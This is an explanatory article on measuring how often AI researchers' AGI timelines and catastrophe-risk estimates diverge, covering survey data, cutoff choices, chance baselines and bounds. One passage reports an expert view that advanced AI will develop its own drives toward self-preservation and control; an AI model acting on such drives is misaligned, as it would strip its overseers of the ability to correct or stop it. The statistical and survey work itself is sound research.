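# How common short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists are in AI researcher surveys

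## The two estimates and the link people expect between them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most or all of the work humans can do. Definitions vary between surveys, but many surveys include questions about both when AGI will arrive and how likely AI is to end in disaster. A respondent's *timeline* is the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance of existing. Their *risk estimate*, often called "p(doom)" in the field, is the probability they put on AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

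Many people assume that those who expect AGI soon fear it and those who expect it late do not. This assumption rests on a causal claim, the *timeline-driven account*, that people's risk estimates differ mainly because their timelines differ. Some respondents don't fit the pattern because they expect AGI within a few years but see little danger, or expect it late in the century but still worry about it. Counting them requires asking the same people for both their timelines and their risk estimates.

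Three groups of surveys can be used for that count. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has polled AI researchers since 2016 and invited about 20,000 of them to its third round in 2023, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had forecast short-run questions accurately in earlier tournaments. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Smaller surveys cover AI safety communities, which are made up of people who work on the dangers of advanced AI or follow the subject closely. Most of them already take those dangers seriously.

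### Why an early date might mean more danger

The timeline-driven account rests on two grounds, and a little arithmetic keeps them apart. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires AGI. Then a person's risk estimate for this century is a product:

> risk by 2100 = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2100)

The right-hand factor is the *conditional risk*. If AGI comes early, researchers and governments have less time to prepare, so the conditional risk goes up. An early timeline also raises the left-hand factor, because more of the danger falls within the period the question covers.

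McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, put rough numbers on the value of preparation. He guessed that if someone had built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, in 2022, the chance of an existential catastrophe would have been 50%. He also guessed that each extra year of alignment work, which is research on making such a system pursue beneficial goals, removes about one percentage point of risk, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. On those figures, the risk would be 42% if superintelligence arrived in 2030 and 12% if it arrived in 2060.

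But the calculation only produces that relation among people who share McAleese's starting point, and he thought the true starting level could be anywhere between 10% and 90%. At the same reduction of one point a year, someone who starts at 15% and expects superintelligence in 2030 ends at 7%, while someone who starts at 80% and expects it in 2060 ends at 42%. Both accept that time reduces the risk, yet the person with the earlier date gives the lower estimate. So even if the preparation argument is correct, it may explain little of the disagreement between people.

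There are also reasons to doubt that delay helps at all. McAleese himself raised the *hardware overhang*, a stock of cheap and powerful computers that builds up before anyone knows how to make a superintelligence with it. Once someone learns how, many groups can afford to build one, including groups with no money for a safety team. War or worsening relations between states could also undo the cooperation that a safe transition might need. OpenAI used the overhang to argue for an early date. Its statement, posted on the Alignment Forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, classifies possible futures by timeline and by takeoff speed, the pace at which much stronger systems follow the initial AGI. According to the statement, many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination, partly because a smaller overhang makes a slow takeoff more likely and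 partly because coordination looks easier. The argument depends heavily on takeoff speed, because a late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would leave even more time. Even so, someone who accepts OpenAI's reasoning can consistently hold an early timeline and a low risk estimate.

By contrast, when the question covers a fixed period, two people can give different risk estimates even if they agree completely about how dangerous AGI is. Suppose both hold a conditional risk of 20%, but one gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 and the other gives it 30%. Their risk estimates for the century are then 19% and 6%. If the question covered the next thousand years instead, most of the gap may close.

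The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a follow-up to the XPT, describes an eight-week debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. After the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%. Over a thousand years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes that included a major fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Some of that convergence may come from the wider set of outcomes rather than the longer period, because the institute changed both at once.

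The same study also contains the best evidence against a simple version of the account. Both groups thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%, so the left-hand factor was almost identical. Dividing each group's median risk by this probability gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned, though the calculation is crude because the two medians may belong to different people. The groups also differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. A sceptic of this kind can therefore have a fairly ordinary AGI timeline and still expect that displacement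 to take centuries.

### Four kinds of respondent

A table can sort respondents into two columns, for early and late timelines, and two rows, for high and low risk estimates. The cutoffs are a matter of choice, and they change how many respondents fall in each cell. Four invented respondents, one per cell, are enough to fill the table.

Anna expects AGI by 2032 and puts the risk at 40%, because she doubts anyone will know how to control it by then. Bernard expects it in 2085 and puts the risk at 1%, because he thinks that leaves plenty of time to learn how to control it. Anna and Bernard are on the *expected diagonal*, the two cells people would fill if shorter timelines led to higher risk estimates. Chitra, a *short-timeline optimist*, expects AGI by 2032 but puts the risk at 1%, because she thinks even very clever AI will remain a tool that its owners can switch off. David, a *long-timeline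 pessimist*, expects AGI in 2085 but puts the risk at 40%, because he believes people cannot keep control of anything much more intelligent than themselves and that sixty years of research won't change that. The *off-diagonal share* is the percentage of respondents who resemble Chitra or David.

If the risk question stops at 2100, it is harder to fall into David's cell than Chitra's. By the product above, a person who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by then cannot give more than a 10% chance to a catastrophe from it, however dangerous he thinks AGI would be. Chitra's short timeline doesn't force her risk estimate to be either low or high.

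If there are many Chitras and Davids, something other than timing must cause much of the disagreement. Participants in the adversarial collaboration differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They spent hundreds of hours on the work, and one of the best questions they found about events before 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

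Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. In one, AI is a controllable tool, much like other software, while in the other it is an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives toward self-preservation and control. Neither view includes a timeline. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, traced the disputes mainly to different causal models and forecasts, and much less to moral differences. This is evidence against values as the main cause of disagreement, but timelines could still contribute, since a timeline is itself a forecast.

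The Annas and Bernards are weaker evidence for the account than they look. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suggested that some people may let a general sense of how bad things are influence every specific answer. Someone who does this will give an early date and a high risk together, and so land on the expected diagonal, even though neither answer caused the other. Heninger acknowledged having no good evidence that AI safety researchers do this. Because it remains possible, a small off-diagonal share would fit both Heninger's account and the timeline-driven one, although a large share would still be a real problem for the timeline-driven account.

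### Why famous names and medians cannot give the count

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent people's estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI but gives no arrival dates, so sorting these people into the four cells would require finding their timelines elsewhere. The estimates run from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy down to figures such as 20% for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Field added Yann LeCun, another pioneer, who puts the probability at effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that many of the people on its list never stated the period their estimates cover. Some also mean extinction by "doom", while others mean a permanent loss of power.

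Even with better figures, famous examples would not show how common each combination of views is, because journalists and podcast hosts seek out people with strong or unusual opinions. A researcher who expects AGI around 2060 and puts the risk at 5% rarely makes the news. Five famous short-timeline optimists prove that such people exist, but they could be five among ten or five among 20,000.

Surveys with a proper sample solve the problem of fame, but their organisers mostly publish one summary for timelines and another for risk. Those summaries leave the pairing open. Here are five invented respondents, with the same five risk estimates handed out in two different ways:

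| Timeline | Risk estimate, first version | Risk estimate, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 0% |
| 2035 | 20% | 2% |
| 2045 | 5% | 5% |
| 2060 | 2% | 20% |
| 2090 | 0% | 40% |

Both versions have a median timeline of 2045 and a median risk estimate of 5%. In the first, people with earlier timelines always give higher risk estimates, while in the second, everyone except the person in the middle is an exception to that pattern.

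Real figures are just as ambiguous. Grace (2022) reported that the median respondent to the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. But 48% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 25% put it at zero, which leaves about a quarter in between. The median doesn't show whether the respondents who answered zero are the ones who think AGI is far off.

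Comparing medians across years is no more reliable. *AI Impacts Survey*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the group's finding that the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its term for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. The median risk estimate hardly changed over the same period, with half of the 2023 respondents giving 5% or more. This is at best weak evidence against the timeline-driven account, because a median can stay the same while many individual answers move in opposite directions, and because the two medians don't show whether the people who gave earlier dates also gave higher risks.

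To find that out, one needs *respondent-level data*, a file in which each person's answers stay together on one row. Field's survey illustrates the difference. Of his experts, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. With totals so close, a reader might well take them for the same people. From the totals alone, the overlap could be anything from nobody to the whole 42%. Field had the answers person by person and could calculate the correlation, which was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation. The experts who thought AGI remote did tend to think the risks overstated, but there was plenty of room for exceptions. (His statement about distance also mixes a date with a judgement about what deserves worry, so 0.33 is not a clean measure of the link between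 timeline and risk.)

Even with such a file, the analyst can include in the table only people who answered both the chosen timeline question and the chosen risk question. AI Impacts assigned many of its 2023 questions to random subsets of respondents, according to its *FAQ*. Its two types of question that mention extinction were answered by 97% and 95% of respondents, but not everyone got the same version.

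Heninger tried a quick version of this, which he described as a spot check, with the 2022 AI Impacts data. He compared each respondent's probability of human-level AI within ten years with their probability of human extinction through loss of control over it. The answers "didn't look correlated", but he gave no coefficient. He wasn't sure how to interpret the result. The researchers might have been using several detailed models of the future, or they might not have had even a simple one.

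## Setting the cutoffs and working out what chance alone would give

Heninger could report only that the answers "didn't look correlated". To count the exceptions, an analyst has to choose cutoffs between early and late timelines and between low and high risk. The analyst also needs to know how many exceptions would appear if the two answers were unrelated, which is more than most people would guess.

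### Absolute and relative cutoffs

An *absolute* cutoff is a fixed value, such as AGI by 2035 or a risk under 5%. A *relative* cutoff depends on the other respondents' answers. The usual choice is the sample's median, which puts half the respondents on each side (a *median split*). Another is to compare the outer thirds of the sample and leave out the middle third.

Elena, an invented respondent, expects AGI in 2040 and puts the risk at 4%. Her cell depends on the cutoffs:

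| Cutoffs | Elena's timeline | Elena's risk | Her cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: AGI by 2035, risk under 5% | late | low | expected diagonal, with Bernard |
| Medians of a sample: 2050 and 5% | early | low | short-timeline optimist, with Chitra |
| Medians of a sample: 2060 and 1% | early | high | expected diagonal, with Anna |
| Medians of a sample: 2034 and 2% | late | high | long-timeline pessimist, with David |
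| Outer thirds, where the middle third of timelines runs from 2038 to 2065 | middle | any | none |

Absolute cutoffs are useful for counting the people who hold a particular pair of views, as when a ministry wants to know how many researchers expect AGI within ten years and see little danger in it. To test the timeline-driven account's prediction that people who expect AGI sooner than their peers also fear it more, you need relative cutoffs. The labels can then sound odd. Elena, at 4%, counts as a pessimist only because most of the people she is compared with say less than 2%.

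Counts based on absolute cutoffs also depend on how worried the sample is overall. If 95% of respondents put the risk under 5%, most people with early timelines will usually be short-timeline optimists, even if the few worried respondents all have early timelines. Median splits remove this effect, but they can't show whether short-timeline optimists are more common than long-timeline pessimists. When exactly half the sample has early timelines and exactly half gives low risk estimates, these two groups must be the same size. Absolute cutoffs and outer thirds can both show which group is more common.

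Absolute cutoffs go out of date, too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled in *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that it used to take strong evidence to argue for human-level AI in the first half of this century. A 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by contrast, uses 2045 as its example of a *long* timeline. That is the median date that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives for the full automation of remote work. An analyst who defined "early" as "by 2045" would group the bold forecasters of 2016 with some of today's more cautious ones.

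Relative cutoffs change as opinion changes, which makes surveys harder to compare. Altman and Royston (2006) made this complaint about medical research in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, because studies that split at their own medians end up with different cutoffs. Some medical measures have a recognised cutoff, such as a body mass index of 25 for "overweight", but AGI timelines have no agreed one, so an absolute cutoff will usually be a round number.

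The analyst should choose the cutoffs before looking at how the answers pair up. Ten possible dates and ten possible risk levels give a hundred tables, and someone who tries them all can probably find one that supports almost any argument. Altman and Royston warned that choosing the most convincing cutoff after seeing the results exaggerates differences and makes confidence intervals too narrow. According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a set of guidelines for cancer research, a split at the median or another percentile chosen in advance does not introduce bias.

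### What a split throws away

Many statisticians would rather not split the answers at all. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) concluded in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* that splitting is rarely defensible and often misleads. If the median timeline is 2047, a median split puts 2046 and 2048 in opposite groups but 2048 and 2200 in the same one. According to Altman and Royston, splitting one variable at its median loses about as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data.

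A correlation is better than cutoffs for measuring how strongly timelines and risk estimates go together. But calculating the share of researchers who are short-timeline optimists requires cutoffs for what counts as a short timeline and as optimism. It makes sense to report both the correlation and the share.

Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, suggested a compromise between a regression and a median split. To explain a study of income and voting to readers who don't know regression, they compared the top quarter or third with the bottom quarter or third and dropped the middle. With a bell-shaped predictor and the best choice of fraction (27% at each end), this comparison was 81% as efficient as a regression, meaning the regression would need only 81% as much data for the same precision. A median split was 63% as efficient.

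Those percentages apply when the analyst splits one variable and averages the other, so they don't carry over exactly to a table that splits both. The advantage probably carries over in part, because a small error in someone's answer can easily move them across a single cutoff but rarely from one outer third to the other. However, keeping only the outer thirds may remove more than half the sample from the table.

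### The chance baseline

Suppose timelines and risk estimates are unrelated. Under a median split, half the respondents have short timelines and half give low risk estimates, so a quarter (½ × ½) fall in both groups. Each of the other three combinations also makes up a quarter, so short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists together are 50% of the sample.

If four in ten researchers broke the pattern, that would be evidence for a weak pattern, since chance alone gives five in ten. A share above 50% would mean that people with earlier timelines tend to give lower risk estimates.

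With outer thirds, if the two answers are unrelated, each corner of the table holds one ninth of all respondents (⅓ × ⅓), so the two off-diagonal corners together hold about 22%. Comparing that 22% with the 50% from a median split would wrongly suggest a strong link between the answers. One way to avoid this is to report exceptions as a percentage of the people in the four corners only, which brings the baseline back to 50%.

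For absolute cutoffs, the baseline depends on the totals:

> chance share = (early × low) + (late × high)

If 30% of respondents are early and 90% are low-risk, chance alone would make 27% early and low-risk and 7% late and high-risk, for a total of 34%. A survey with that combined share would show no link between timelines and risk, even though about two thirds of its respondents fit the expected pattern of early with high-risk or late with low-risk.

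### From a correlation to a share

Between no link and a perfect one, the number of exceptions depends on how strong the link is. Let *r* be the correlation between earliness and risk. Earliness is the timeline with its sign reversed, so *r* is positive when people with earlier timelines give higher risks. If the answers follow a *bivariate normal* distribution, in which each set of answers forms a bell curve and the scatter plot forms an oval cloud, then a median split gives:

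> off-diagonal share = arccos(r) / π

Here arccos(r) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is *r*. In degrees, divide by 180 instead of π.

The formula follows from a result in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (Meyer, 2009), which traces the result to Stieltjes in 1889. The probability that both answers fall below their medians is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). By symmetry, the probability that both fall above is the same, so the expected share on the diagonal is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The expected share off the diagonal is 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π, which equals arccos(r)/π.

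This can also be shown geometrically. Stretching the scatter plot until its oval cloud becomes round tilts the two median lines, so they no longer meet at right angles. The two off-diagonal regions become opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(*r*). A round cloud is equally dense in every direction, so each wedge's share of the people equals its share of the full circle. At *r* = 0.5, each angle is 60 degrees, so the two wedges cover 120 of the 360 degrees and together hold one third of the people.

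The table gives the off-diagonal share for several correlations. The last column, calculated from the same distribution, gives the share of all respondents in the two off-diagonal corners when the cutoffs are set at the outer thirds.

| Correlation between earliness and risk | Median split | Outer thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.8 | about 20% | 2% |

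The share under a median split would fall to 10% only if *r* were about 0.95, and few pairs of opinions in any survey correlate that strongly. Even the heights of fathers and sons had a correlation of only 0.40 in Karl Pearson's data from 1896. At that value, 37% of the pairs would combine a taller-than-median father with a shorter-than-median son or the reverse. Field's correlation of 0.33 between thinking AGI remote and thinking the risks overstated would correspond to about 39%, though the formula fits his data only loosely because his experts answered on an agreement scale.

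Finding many exceptions therefore doesn't refute the timeline-driven account, which is that risk estimates differ *mainly* because timelines differ. "Mainly" could be taken to mean that timelines explain more than half of the variance in risk estimates. That proportion is *r* squared, so *r* would have to exceed 0.71, and the off-diagonal share would have to be below 25%. If the share were 33%, timelines would explain only a quarter of the variance. The 25% threshold is a little strict, because measurement noise also creates exceptions.

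### When the formula misleads

On a scatterplot, survey answers about AI rarely form a neat oval, because risk estimates tend to pile up near zero with a tail that runs to 100%, and a few timelines lie centuries away. The median split itself still works, since replacing every number with its logarithm moves nobody across the median. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an insurance textbook, shows this with *Blomqvist's beta*, a measure of association that amounts to the on-diagonal share minus the off-diagonal share. In its example, beta between insurance coverage and claim size is 0.3 with or without logarithms, which corresponds to an off-diagonal share of 35%.

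An ordinary correlation does change with the scale, and then the formula gives the wrong share. In the version of the earlier table where everyone with an earlier timeline gives a higher risk, none of the five invented respondents is an exception. Yet the ordinary correlation between earliness and risk is only 0.76, because the points lie on a curve instead of a straight line. From 0.76, the formula predicts that 22% of people are exceptions.

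A *rank correlation* solves this problem. Spearman's version replaces each answer with its place in the order and then correlates the places, which gives exactly 1 for those five people. Kendall's version takes every pair of respondents and subtracts the proportion of pairs that break the pattern from the proportion that follow it. Meyer's formulas convert either one into the *r* of the bivariate normal:

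> r = 2 sin(π × Spearman / 6)
>
> r = sin(π × Kendall / 2)

A Spearman correlation of 0.5 gives an *r* of 0.52 and an off-diagonal share of about 33%. A Kendall correlation is even easier to convert because, under the normal assumption, the share is (1 − Kendall)/2, so a Kendall correlation of 0.3 gives 35%.

The conversion still assumes that some rescaling of the two questions would turn the answers into an oval cloud. Without that assumption, a rank correlation only loosely limits the share. Kokol Bukovšek, Košir and colleagues (2019) worked out the limits in *Relation between Blomqvist's beta and other measures of concordance of copulas*. By their results, a Spearman correlation of 0.5 is compatible with any off-diagonal share from 0% to 69%. To reach 69%, the people at the extremes would have to follow the pattern perfectly while everyone in the middle was above one median and below the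 other. Real respondents are unlikely to do that, but the range is a good reason to count the exceptions directly whenever the data file is available.

Ties at the cutoff are another problem, because many people give the same few answers, such as 5%, 10% or 50% for risk and 2030, 2040 or 2050 for timelines. Suppose the median risk is 5%, and 20% of respondents gave exactly that answer. If most of them have early timelines, counting them as low-risk makes them short-timeline optimists, while counting them as high-risk puts them on the expected diagonal. The off-diagonal share can move by up to 20 percentage points. Rank correlations have a standard treatment for ties (tied people share the average of their places), but two-by-two tables don't, so the analyst should count the ties both ways and publish both results. For outer thirds, when answers can take only a few values, Gelman and Park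 advise merging neighbouring values until the high and low groups each contain between a quarter and a third of the sample.

### Bounds from separate totals

Often the file isn't available, and a reader has only one total for timelines and another for risk. These totals still limit the size of each cell. Suppose 60% of respondents are early and 70% are low-risk. The two groups add up to 130% of the sample, so at least 30% of respondents must be in both. At most 60% can be in both, because only 60% are early. Short-timeline optimists therefore make up between 30% and 60% of the sample, and 42% (0.6 × 0.7) if the answers are independent.

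These limits are known as *Fréchet bounds*. *Bin-CE*, a paper on combining outcomes in medical studies, states them for any two yes-or-no outcomes: the overlap is at least the sum of the two shares minus 1 (or zero, if that is negative), and at most the smaller share. Once the overlap is known, subtraction fills in the rest of the table:

| Cell | Smallest overlap | Independence | Largest overlap |
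|---|---|---|---|
| Early, low risk (short-timeline optimists) | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Early, high risk | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Late, low risk | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| Late, high risk (long-timeline pessimists) | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Off-diagonal share | 30% | 54% | 90% |

With these totals, the off-diagonal share cannot fall below 30%, however closely risk estimates follow timelines, so a share of 30% is not evidence against the timeline-driven account. Similarly, if a researcher with the full file found that 35% of the sample were short-timeline optimists, that group would be large but still smaller than chance alone would produce.

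The bounds are most useful when the totals are lopsided. If 20% of respondents are early and 95% are low-risk, then short-timeline optimists make up between 15% and 20%, which for most purposes is as good as a count. When both totals are 50%, as they are when the cutoffs are the published medians, the bounds run from 0% to 50%, which is too wide to be useful.

### How sure a count can be

A survey reaches only some of the people it is about, so its off-diagonal share will differ somewhat from the true one. *Comparison of correlation-based measures of concordance in terms of asymptotic variance* (2020) gives the large-sample variance of Blomqvist's beta as 1 − beta², before dividing by the number of respondents. Translated into a share *s* among *n* respondents, this gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of:

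> s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If 40% of 100 respondents are exceptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%, which barely rules out that timelines and risk are unrelated. With 1,000 respondents, it runs from 37% to 43%.

MacCallum and colleagues showed how badly a small sample can mislead. They drew 50 cases from a simulated population in which two variables had a correlation of 0.40. After they split both variables at the median, the two cells consistent with a positive correlation held 13 cases each and the two off-diagonal cells held 12 each. The off-diagonal share was therefore 48%, with a confidence interval from 34% to 62%. That is close to the chance baseline of 50%, although the formula gives 37% for the population. A researcher who reported only the 48% might have concluded that the variables were unrelated, even though their correlation in the same 50 cases was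 0.30 and statistically significant.

### The procedure

1. Choose one timeline question and one risk question, and record the exact wording of each.
2. Keep only the respondents who answered both, and state how many there are.
3. Before looking at how the answers pair up, choose several sets of cutoffs: the sample's medians, its outer thirds and at least two absolute pairs, such as AGI by 2035 with a risk under 5% and AGI by 2045 with a risk under 10%.
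4. Decide where ties go, then repeat the count with the ties on the other side.
5. For each set of cutoffs, publish the number of people in every cell. The off-diagonal total alone can hide a large group of Chitras and an almost empty cell of Davids.
6. Multiply the separate totals to get the share that chance alone would give, and print it beside the observed share.
7. Put a 95% confidence interval around each share. When a cell holds only a handful of people, use a method made for small counts, such as the Wilson interval, because the simple formula can produce limits below zero.
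8. Report Spearman's or Kendall's rank correlation, and compare the share it implies with the share from the median split. If they are far apart, look for ties or an odd pattern in the middle of the sample.
9. If only separate totals exist, give the smallest possible share, the largest possible share and the share under independence, and don't choose a single figure from within that range.

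## Choosing which timeline question and which risk question to pair

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every job. The two groups' combined answers were 69 years apart.

The question about tasks concerned HLMI, which means unaided machines doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about jobs concerned *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do each one better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116.

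The gap was more than sixty years in each of the first three surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the dates from a fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
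| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This is strange, because a job is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which job would be left.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. Also, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, people had to give dates for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Answering these questions first may have made them more cautious. The preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) adds two more possibilities. People may think of occupations, but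 not tasks, as including physical work, or they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

The survey's other answers count somewhat against the physical-work explanation. When respondents named a job they expected to be among the last automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Healthcare practitioners, the category that includes surgeons, got 56. Respondents also expected it to take 17 years before machines could wire a new house, and 19 before machines could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper.

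The instruction about disruption is important for counting exceptions. Suppose a respondent thinks AI will probably wreck civilisation before it can do every job. Asked about FAOL, she may give a very late date, or "never", because of that pessimism, and so be classed as a long-timeline pessimist. The HLMI instruction is to set that possibility aside. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned like this, but the chance that some did is a good reason to use HLMI dates where both are available.

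### How many people a definition moves

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Only about 15% answered 20 years or less for FAOL. A 2043 cutoff would therefore count about half the sample as having short timelines if the question is about HLMI, but only about 15% if it is about FAOL.

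Choosing between HLMI and FAOL dates can change which kind of exception is more common. In the same survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, so 62% are low-risk if the cutoff is 10%. If timelines and risk estimates were unrelated, 31% of respondents would be short-timeline optimists and 19% would be long-timeline pessimists using HLMI dates. Using FAOL dates, the shares would be 9% and 32%. These are chance baselines, not counts of actual respondents.

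Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. The merged forecast makes sense as a headline figure, but using the merged answers to count exceptions would be a mistake. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so a single cutoff would sort respondents partly by which question they got. Splitting each group at its own median avoids this.

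### Physical work and computer work

HLMI covers every task, including physical ones such as plumbing. Other surveys, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, ask only about cognitive work. Surveys also define HLMI differently. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used the label for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That includes manual work, but the machine doesn't have to master every profession, outperform the typical worker or be cheaper.

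If AGI is defined by mental work alone, some researchers may say it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, covers an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the technology news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Two thirds therefore had timelines of 2031 or earlier. The sample is small, and these people answered almost two years after AI Impacts' fourth survey, so the definition may explain only part of the difference from that earlier survey's date of 2042.

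A count works better when its timeline question covers the capability the respondent fears. Fatima, another invented respondent, expects AI to do all computer work by 2032 but doesn't expect robots to match plumbers until 2070. She puts the risk at 30% because she thinks an AI could design a lethal virus long before it could do a plumber's work. If the survey asks about HLMI, she counts as a long-timeline pessimist, like David. If it asks about computer work, she belongs with Anna, who expects AGI soon and fears it. The danger Fatima fears is six years away in both cases, so she looks like an exception only because of the HLMI question.

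### Three kinds of risk question

A *conditional* question tells the respondent to assume that AGI exists. An *open-ended* question asks how likely a catastrophe is, with no assumption and no deadline. A *fixed-date* question asks how likely it is by a stated year. AI Impacts used all three in 2023, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording and the results:

| Kind | What AI Impacts asked about | Median | Mean |
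|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | An "extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming HLMI exists at some point | 5% | 9% |
| Open-ended | Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Fixed-date | The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Someone who thinks AGI is three centuries away can still answer 80% to the conditional question, and can give a high answer to the open-ended one if they think AGI is likely to arrive eventually. They can't consistently give a high answer to the fixed-date question, which covers only the next 100 years. In 2023 the 100-year limit lowered the mean answer by less than two points, which isn't surprising because the combined forecast put HLMI only 24 years away.

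The 9% mean is harder to explain. If a catastrophe requires HLMI, assuming HLMI should raise the estimate or leave it unchanged, yet the conditional question had the lowest mean of the three. Some respondents may fear a catastrophe from AI that falls short of HLMI. The format probably matters too, since the conditional question asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

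The conditional question is the best of the three for testing whether people with earlier timelines think AGI is more *dangerous*, because it keeps the chance of arrival out of the risk estimate. It also has the most answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, with 2,704 responses compared with 655 for the 100-year question. In the same survey, 1,714 people gave HLMI dates. If the questions were assigned independently, close to 1,700 of them would also have answered the conditional question, but only about 400 would have answered the 100-year one.

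### What a deadline does

The product in the first section treated AGI's arrival as a single event before 2100. Splitting the time until then into periods gives a more exact version:

> risk by 2100 = sum over periods of P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given that arrival)

Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2050, 40% between 2050 and 2080, 20% between 2080 and 2100, and 10% later or never. She puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 40% if AGI arrives in the first period, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, partly because an AGI that arrives in 2095 has only five years to cause one. Her overall estimate of the risk by 2100 is 12% + 12% + 2% = 26%.

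Even if every conditional risk were 100%, the sum would only reach the chance of AGI by 2100. So when a catastrophe needs AGI first, the cap that makes David's cell hard to fill is:

> risk by 2100 ≤ P(AGI by 2100)

Someone whose timeline is later than 2100 must therefore put the risk by 2100 below 50%. If an analyst defined "late" as after 2100 and "high" risk as 50% or more, the table could not include any long-timeline pessimists, whatever the respondents believed.

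More ordinary cutoffs produce a milder version of the same problem. Imagine four groups of equal size, in which views about the danger of AGI have nothing to do with timelines:

| Group | P(AGI by 2100) | Conditional risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pessimists | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Early optimists | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Late pessimists | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Late optimists | 40% | 10% | 4% |

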